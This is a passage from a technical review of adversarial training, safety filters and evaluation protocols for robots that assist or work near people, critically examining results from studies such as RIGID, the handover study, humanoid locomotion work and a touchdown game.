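MCLQ also had the shortest planning time per action in all three tasks. Although it adds a search to a linear-quadratic solution, it solves its approximation only once, whereas the older methods solve theirs repeatedly.

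The simulated people in these tests pursued their own goals with some random error. They weren't trying to hurt the robot's performance, so the results describe ordinary encounters rather than the worst case. In the third task, a second robot arm played the human, and the first arm had to avoid touching it. Grasping an object broke the method's assumption of smooth motion, so the researchers split the task into reaching and placing.

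The researchers then tested MCLQ with 24 people and a small drone. Each participant fetched Lego blocks from three stations around a room and built a tower in the middle, while the drone circled the tower. The participants spent five minutes with MCLQ and five with the better of the two linear-quadratic methods, without knowing which was which. A "collision" meant that the drone came within half a metre of the person.

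MCLQ had significantly fewer collisions and completed more circuits, although the difference in circuits wasn't significant (p = 0.14). The drone therefore doesn't seem to have become safer by making less progress. Participants also rated it as safer and more attentive. The paper reports these results as F-tests, but the p-values for collisions and circuits match those of t-tests with the same numbers. The tests also have 86 degrees of freedom, more than 24 people with two conditions each would give, so they may treat repeated measurements of one person as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. None of the participants were told to make the drone fail.

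### A trained adversary inside a safety filter

Training and online computation can also be combined. A *safety filter* checks each action that the robot's ordinary policy proposes and overrides it if it could lead to an unavoidable failure. Suppose the robot hand from the earlier example is 12 centimetres from the face and moving at 4 centimetres per step. After one step, the gap may be down to 7 centimetres. A hand that hasn't braked would then need 9 centimetres to be sure of avoiding contact, so the filter rejects any action that keeps the speed up. It allows braking, because the hand would then need only 4.

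For a larger system, nobody can compute these distances exactly, so Hsu and colleagues learn them. They train a safety policy against an adversary that disturbs the car's motion to cause a failure. The adversary updates more often than the safety policy, which keeps it close to a best response. The method also stores the strongest past safety policies and adversaries, and samples the more successful adversaries more often.

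The car game is small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could check this training against the exact solution, which is not possible for assistive tasks. They attacked three versions of the filter with the exact worst-case disturbance.

| How the filter checks a proposed action | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Asks the learned critic whether the state is safe | 94% |
| Simulates the safety policy against the learned adversary | 99% |
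| Simulates the safety policy and bounds the effect of every allowed disturbance, 50 steps ahead | 100% |

The third version computes a region that contains every position the car could reach, and checks that the region stays clear of obstacles. Passing this check proves that the car will stay safe for a limited time, provided that the model and the disturbance limits are right. The critic also reached 100% when the researchers required a small extra clearance, which they had to tune manually. All the runs began in states from which the learned safety policy could survive the exact adversary, so the percentages don't cover states where that policy fails. In one slice of the state space, the policy failed from about 10% of the truly safe states.

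A weak adversary is more dangerous in a filter than in training, because the filter may approve a harmful action while someone is in contact with the robot. In the same slice, the learned adversary missed 12% of the states in which the safety policy would fail against the exact adversary.

In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) simulate a single match against the learned adversary, because bounding every disturbance made an earlier filter intervene several times as often as necessary. Their filter simulates the robot taking the proposed action and then following its safety policy against the adversary. It approves the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling. The filter ran in real time on two four-legged robots, using a 36-dimensional model too large for grid-based methods, and protected them against tugging and terrain that the simulator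 didn't include.

Later work extends this approach. *MAGICS* (2024) changes the training so that it provably converges to a local equilibrium, and Wu and colleagues use it to build filters for their touchdown game. *Deception Game*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, adds the robot's changing uncertainty about other agents to the game. This matters for assistance, because a filter may allow too much if it treats the person's goal as known, and too little if it never learns anything about the person. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains the filter inside a learned model of the world instead of a physics simulator. It ends an imagined session when the predicted state is too unlike the training data, which stops the adversary from exploiting states where the model's predictions are unreliable.

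For a washing robot, a designer could replace the disturbance with a simulated patient. The adversaries from minimax training wouldn't be ideal, because they learned to lower the task reward and the filter needs an adversary that seeks out dangerous contact. The filter also needs a safe fallback, such as standing still for a four-legged robot. A robot lifting someone out of a chair can't simply stop or let go.

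### Choosing between planning and training

Online planning suits tasks in which the danger is a few seconds away, provided the planning horizon is long enough. A planner with a two-step horizon would account for only 8 of the 9 centimetres that the robot hand needs, and would accept a gap of 8.5 centimetres even though a collision was already unavoidable. When a robot dresses someone, a badly placed sleeve may cause trouble half a minute later. A robot can learn about such delayed effects through minimax training, and a planner could use the critic from that training to estimate what happens after its last step.

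Contact slows the search down. If M and N are both 20, MCLQ simulates 420 versions of a 30-step plan for every action, or 12,600 steps. RIGID ran 13 steps a second on one core, including learning, and at that speed the search would take about 16 minutes per action. A trained policy runs its network only once per action. A GPU could run many searches in parallel, but each search tests its changes one after another, so parallel simulation would help less than it does in training. Christie and Losey list slow simulation as the method's main limitation.

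The time a robot spends computing delays its reaction to the human. If the robot hand starts braking one step late, it needs a gap of 14 centimetres instead of 9. A planner that takes a tenth of a second longer than a trained policy has to keep a larger gap to allow for that delay, so it may make less progress even if its plans are better.

Both approaches depend on the simulator. A planner can correct small errors because it starts from fresh measurements at every step, while a policy can be trained on many different bodies and strengths. If the planner's model is badly wrong, say about how far a stiff shoulder turns, its first mistake may happen with a patient. A designer can search for a fixed policy's weaknesses before anyone uses it. This is harder with a planner that uses random search, because it may produce different plans in the same situation.

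The choice also depends on whether the designer has equations for the system. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recommends grid methods for small systems with known equations, and reinforcement learning when the designer can run the system but has no equations for it. A simulated patient in contact with a robot is closer to the second case. For a drone or a wheeled robot that only has to keep clear of people, MCLQ looks like the better option, since the model is simple and the margin is easy to adjust. For washing and dressing, it makes more sense to train the robot against adversaries and add a filter for a few clearly defined dangers, such as a tool approaching the eyes.

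## Measuring whether the trained robot is more robust

After ten rounds of alternation, a robot can usually cope with the adversaries it trained with, but that is weak evidence that it can cope with a new one. To find out whether the training helped, the designer has to stop updating the robot and attack it with new adversaries, then do the same to a robot that had ordinary training.

### A test protocol

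1. Freeze the robot together with any safety filter or planner that will run on it. Also freeze a comparison robot that had the same amount of training without an adversary.
2. Write down the pass marks before looking at any results.
3. Train new adversaries against each robot from at least five random seeds. Give each one at least as many steps as the adversaries had in training, and preferably as many as the robot had. Start some from scratch, and give some a different measure of naturalness.
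4. Play every adversary, old and new, against every robot. Record task success, contact force and collisions separately.
5. Replay the most harmful adversaries in new sessions.
6. Test with ordinary simulated humans, including bodies, strengths and habits that the robot has never met.
7. Test with people, first through a headset and then with the real robot at reduced speed and force. Some should simply accept help, and others should try to make the robot fail.

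With RIGID's settings, five adversaries that train for as many steps as the robot take about 240 core-hours for each robot under test.

In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to take a parcel from a partner. Their evaluation is a good model for several of these steps. A control robot had the same extra training as the improved one, but without the improvement. Every robot faced the same 200 scenarios, and the main robots also faced a second set that had not been used in any design decision. For one comparison, the researchers wrote down beforehand that they would count a difference of under five points as equal. Repeated tests of the same pair differed by up to 2.5 points because the contact simulation doesn't repeat exactly. With 200 sessions, sampling error adds as much as seven points either way, so a three-point improvement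 in such a test could easily be noise.

For ordinary humans, Wang and colleagues require minimum success rates in GenPHRI on both the training bodies and held-out ones. Their warning signs include a gap in success rate of more than 0.25 between the two groups and a spread of more than 0.5 across humans. These limits are generous, since a robot could succeed every time with one patient and half the time with another without exceeding the limit on spread.

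Success and safety need separate columns because a policy that succeeds more often can also collide more often. On *HARP-Bench*, π0 had the highest success rate of four learned policies, 19%, but it collided with the person in 21% of episodes. ACT, an older imitation-learning policy, succeeded in 10% of episodes and collided in 10%.

### What an attack can and can't show

If a simulated patient within the allowed limits makes the robot press on their throat, this proves the robot has that weakness, at least in the simulator. A failed attack proves much less, because a longer search might still find something worse. Proving that no attack would succeed requires a method that covers every allowed behaviour, like the car filter that bounded every disturbance, and nobody has one for a patient in contact with a robot.

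The same problem affects comparisons between robots, so every adversary should be tested against every robot. Suppose an adversary trained against the old robot cuts that robot's success rate to 50%, and one trained against the new robot cuts the new robot's rate to 70%. If the old robot's adversary then cuts the new robot's rate to 45%, the second search missed an attack that the first one found, and the 70% figure made the new robot look more robust than it is.

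The worst score can also underestimate the robot's robustness. If the designer scores 20 adversaries over 50 sessions each, and the robot's true success rate against each is 80%, the worst of the 20 scores will be about 69% by chance. Replaying the worst adversaries in new sessions removes this bias.

Tests with ordinary humans can put an upper bound on the robot's failure rate. If the designer draws 100 humans at random from a population and the robot fails with none of them, its failure rate in that population is below 3% with 95% confidence. Tests with adversaries give no such bound, because training doesn't draw adversaries at random from the allowed set.

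### RIGID's results on the itch task

He and colleagues carried out much of this protocol for the itch-scratching robots. They summarized each natural-adversarial frontier as the area under its curve, with naturalness on the horizontal axis and adversarialness on the vertical one. The area is larger for a robot that fails with natural humans than for one that fails only with very unnatural ones.

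| Training | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Several training humans | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Retraining on found failures | 0.473 | 1.0 |

The second robot trained with three human policies that started from different random seeds, an approach adapted from Czempin and Gleave. PALM, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, trains the robot with a varied set of humans. It learns to summarize the current human's motion as a few numbers, which the robot uses to adapt.

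The last robot is the ordinary robot trained further, with the hand-picked harmful humans in 15% of its practice and the original human in the rest. The researchers ran only one round and didn't attack the new robot and retrain it again. The new robot's area was a quarter smaller than the ordinary robot's, and it still succeeded every time with ordinary humans.

Adversarialness runs from 0, for a total penalty of 200 points, to 1, for 1,400 points or more. Averaged over all levels of naturalness, the retrained robot therefore lost about 190 fewer points to its worst human. However, every penalty above 1,400 points also scores 1, so the area doesn't show whether a failure was bad or catastrophic.

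The area also doesn't show where on the frontier the failures lie. A robot with an adversarialness of 0.5 at every level of naturalness has an area of 0.5. So does a robot that fails completely with the less natural half of humans and never with the other half, although the second robot would be much safer to use. He et al. therefore recommend looking at the whole curve.

They write that the existing robustness methods improve on ordinary training by this measure. Their table supports this for training with several humans but not for PALM, whose area of 0.668 is worse than the ordinary robot's 0.630. One possible reason is that PALM trained with itches anywhere on both arms, while the standard task had two fixed spots, so it may have prepared for a different range of movements. The gaps of 0.04 and 0.05 may also be due to chance, since the table gives no spread across seeds and robots that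 differed only in their seed had visibly different frontiers.

The retrained robot's lead is larger, but the same tool produced its training cases and scored it. RIGID can search for new attacks on the retrained robot, but it still uses the same kind of discriminator and so tends to miss the same kinds of attack. This matters because a system can resist familiar attacks and still fail against new ones, as the Go program did. A search using RIGID's other measure of naturalness, the statistical distance, would have been a more independent test.

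The four robots also didn't include a control that had the extra training without the harmful humans, so some of the improvement may have come from practising for longer.

### Newcomers, an expert and raters

The headset tests described earlier involved two robots with ordinary training. The eight newcomers first watched three successful sessions, then made similar movements in their own way. The researchers plotted the newcomers' sessions along with those of the expert, the researcher who tried to make the robots fail. All of these sessions lay inside the frontier.

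The expert found the robot with the smaller area harder to break. He et al. take this as evidence that the area can predict how a robot will perform in use. But with only two robots, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

The newcomers also tested the robot only mildly, because they were imitating the reference movements. Even if none of eight randomly chosen people had trouble with a robot, as many as 31% of the population still might.

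Fifteen other people took part in a check of whether the naturalness score agrees with human judgement. They saw a reference movement next to one of RIGID's movements and one of the newcomers', and chose which of the two was closer to the reference. The two movements had similar scores and, as expected, the raters had no strong preference. But each of the two was shown as a single still frame, so the raters couldn't judge speed or timing. The discriminator also scores one moment at a time, so this study couldn't have exposed that weakness.

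Two smaller groups of five each rated 30 pairs of movements. When two movements were similarly natural but differed in adversarialness, the first group tended to rate the more adversarial one as more dangerous. When two movements were similarly adversarial, the second group tended to rate the one with the higher naturalness score as closer to the reference.

No newcomer or expert tried the retrained robot. The evidence that retraining made it more robust comes entirely from simulated humans.

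### Several rounds against a simulated body

No published study of physical assistance appears to have run several full rounds of training against an adversary with a human body. He and colleagues used such an adversary for one round. Ban and colleagues simulate a whole body, but their simulated person cooperates with the robot. In the grasping study, real people acted as adversaries, but they pulled on objects, not on the robot. So it is still unknown whether a washing robot would be much better after five rounds than after one, or whether training would mostly cycle.

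The handover study by Khoshnazar and colleagues comes closest to the full procedure in some respects. The humanoid and its partner took turns training, switching every ten updates until each had completed 800, and a physical parcel passed between them. But the partner was only a hand with realistic limits on speed and acceleration, and it shared the robot's reward.

Any delay reduced the shared reward, so the partner always began its offer immediately, and the robot learned to rely on this timing and grab the parcel at a fixed moment of the reach. When the same partner started one second late, most handovers failed. Including a store of up to eight earlier partners in the training did not prevent this, because they had all learned the same timing.

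The repair was 300 more updates in which the partner waited for a random time of up to one second. The robot couldn't observe this waiting time directly. The table gives success rates in percent for two training seeds.

| Partner | Before | Extra training only | Extra training with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own partner, starting at once | 95.0 / 87.0 | 97.5 / 91.5 | 95.5 / 93.0 |
| Own partner, one second late | 6.0 / 33.5 | 28.0 / 33.5 | 93.5 / 89.0 |
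| Unfamiliar scripted partners | 30.5 / 30.5 | 35.0 / 41.0 | 80.5 / 80.0 |

Random delays require far less computation than a learned adversary, and here they fixed most of the problem without reducing ordinary performance. They also made the robot gentler. With held-out partners, the share of handovers in which it pressed on the partner's hand with more than 20 newtons fell from 10.7% to 1.9% for one seed and from 7.9% to 2.5% for the other.

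The robot still failed almost every time with one scripted partner. This partner held on to the parcel until the robot had kept still for a moment, and withdrew for good if the robot pulled the parcel more than three centimetres before then, much like a patient who pulls away after a tug. Success with this partner was 4.0% and 3.5% before the repair and 2.0% and 0.0% after it. Further training with learned partners who waited for the robot to hold still raised success with those partners to 79% and 88%, but success with the scripted partner reached only 3.5% and 1.5%.

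The researchers found the timing problem by changing one property of the partner at a time. An adversary that controlled the partner's start time would probably have found it too, because a one-second delay does so much damage. For an assistive robot, using adversaries to find a weakness and then randomizing whatever they exploited may work well. This approach needs fewer rounds than training the robot against each new adversary.

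### Comparison with domain randomization

Minimax training should have to beat domain randomization, the obvious alternative, which takes less computing. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a humanoid with 29 joints that walked over rough ground and copied recorded human movements. The adversary distorts the robot's sensor readings, commands and motor strength instead of acting through a body, and its reward rises when the robot tilts, wobbles or falls. Training alternates between the adversary and a pretrained robot.

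The random disturbances and the learned attacks were of the same kinds and had the same maximum size, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Disturbance in the test | Trained without disturbances | Domain randomization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

Domain randomization prepared the robot well for random disturbances but did not prepare it for those chosen by an adversary. Tests with only random disturbances would have shown a three-point difference between the two methods.

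The 95.7% result calls for more caution because Zhang and colleagues don't describe training a new attacker against the finished robot. If the attacker in this test came from the robot's own training, the result shows that the robot can resist an attacker it has already faced, and a new one might do much better.

Tests on a real robot avoid that problem because no attacker chose the terrain. Each robot tried to cross each of five kinds of terrain 20 times. The adversarially trained robot succeeded 17 times on stairs and 18 times on slopes, compared with 9 and 11 for the robot trained with domain randomization. On grass the scores were 19 and 16, a difference that could easily be chance. Over all five terrains, the totals were 90 and 64 out of 100. In a 48-second dance, the robot trained with domain randomization lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained robot finished.

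This is good evidence that learned attacks can be worth the computation they require for balance, but it doesn't settle the question for assistance. In the earlier friction tests on simulated bodies, domain randomization sometimes did better than a population of adversaries, and in the handover task random delays alone fixed most failures. Randomization seems to work best when the designer already knows what to vary. With a simulated patient, the harmful behaviour may be a particular sequence of movements that random variation would rarely produce.

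### Exploitability in a competitive game

The touchdown game of Wu and colleagues is one of the few robot tasks with a published estimate of exploitability. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The two sides are identical, so V* is 0, and a robot's exploitability is the share of games the strongest opponent wins against it minus the share that opponent loses.

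The method first trains a safety filter against an adversary that tries to cause failures. It then trains the players with the filter switched on, against both current and stored opponents, and keeps the filter on after training. The strongest opponent had a net win rate of 0.11 against the resulting robots, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 against robots from eight other methods. If no games were drawn, the opponent won about 56% of games at a net win rate of 0.11 and about 88% at 0.75.

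These opponents came from a fixed pool of policies produced by the nine methods. None had trained specifically to beat the robot under test, so 0.11 is a lower bound on the true exploitability, apart from sampling error. Freezing the best robot and training a few new opponents against it would give a tighter estimate.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter leaves equilibrium policies unexploitable if the opponent makes only safe moves too. The figure stayed low even against the many opponents in the pool that had no filter. Still, it would be hard to defend the assumption that a patient in pain makes only safe moves.

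In ten trials per role against a person, the real robot scored seven times as the attacker and held the line seven times as the defender. The next-best method succeeded five and six times, but ten trials per role are too few to show a real difference. One of the other robots broke no safety rules as a defender because it wandered passively across the field and never stopped the person. The best robot still broke a safety rule in two of its ten attacks and one of its ten defences, which may be tolerable in a game but not when a robot is washing someone's face.

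### Current policies and disruptive people

Large general-purpose robot policies can fail even without a learned adversary. On *HRIBench*, the best success rate was 53% when a person gave instructions, 50% when the person worked alongside the robot, and 10% when the person disrupted the task. All three policies scored exactly 10% in the last case, which fits three successes in 30 attempts. If so, the true rate could be from about 2% to 27%.

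*HRIBench* fixes the intruders' schedule in advance and uses the same one for every policy. This makes the comparison fair, but the intruders don't search for weaknesses, so worst-case success may be below 10%. The policies often continued with their original plan after the person changed the scene.

A scripted program on *HARP-Bench* completed essentially every interruption episode when it knew what the person was doing, which shows that such tasks are feasible. Without that information it completed almost none, even though it knew where all the objects were. The learned policies averaged between 3% and 9%. These robots may benefit more from better perception of what the person is doing than from practice against a stronger opponent.

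Training with scripted interruptions has had mixed results on real robot arms. In *HRIBench*, adding simulated practice to 20 real demonstrations raised success in one disruption task from 0 out of 10 to 4 out of 10. In *HARP-Bench*, a robot trained only on simulated interruptions failed all 30 real trials, as did the robot trained without them. The tasks and robots differ too much to tell whether the real demonstrations explain the better result in *HRIBench*. A robot that can't yet handle a scripted interruption would gain little from training against a minimax adversary, which will find the same failure using much more computation.

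### Keeping ordinary performance

Training a robot to be more robust usually makes it serve cooperative people worse. This happened in the itch task with both PALM and training with several humans, and it can also happen when an adversary attacks constantly. Zhang and colleagues found that robots trained under constant attack did worse in undisturbed tests as the attacks grew stronger, and that their performance dropped more than that of robots trained with domain randomization. They suggest that the robot detects the constant disturbance and becomes overcautious.

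Their remedy is to charge the adversary for each attack. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r^A_t\Big] - \lambda \sum_t b_t,$$

where r^A_t is its reward for destabilizing the robot, b_t is 1 if it attacks at step t and 0 otherwise, and λ here is the price of an attack. The adversary learns to leave the robot alone on flat ground and strike as it steps onto a staircase. With λ near 0.1, the robot performed best. At lower prices the adversary wasted attacks on stable moments, and at higher ones it attacked too rarely to teach the robot much. The resulting robot even followed speed commands slightly better than the domain-randomized one when nothing disturbed it, with an average error of 0.195 metres per second instead of 0.206.

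A simulated patient could be penalized in a similar way for every abrupt movement. It would then flinch mainly when the robot is badly placed and behave normally for most of each session. Making 15% of the simulated humans harmful, as in the itch retraining, is a cruder method because those humans may be difficult throughout a session.

Wu and colleagues instead leave accident avoidance to the filter, so that the task policy can be trained to win. This worked only when the policy had trained with the filter. Adding the filter to robots already trained by the other methods made them up to 22 percentage points safer in the symmetric game, but changed their win rates by at most seven points. In an attack-and-defence version, it cut one robot's win rate from 68% to 46% without making it any safer. The policy kept proposing moves that the filter rejected. A designer who adds a filter to a finished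 washing robot should therefore expect to retrain the robot and repeat the whole test.

Small losses in reliability with ordinary humans are hard to detect. If a robot succeeds with about 95% of them, it takes roughly 300 sessions with the old version and 300 with the new one to show that success has fallen by less than five points. A simulator running at RIGID's speed can finish each set in under an hour on one core. With real patients, 600 sessions would be a large trial, so a robot could go into use without anyone noticing that its success rate had dropped by a few points.
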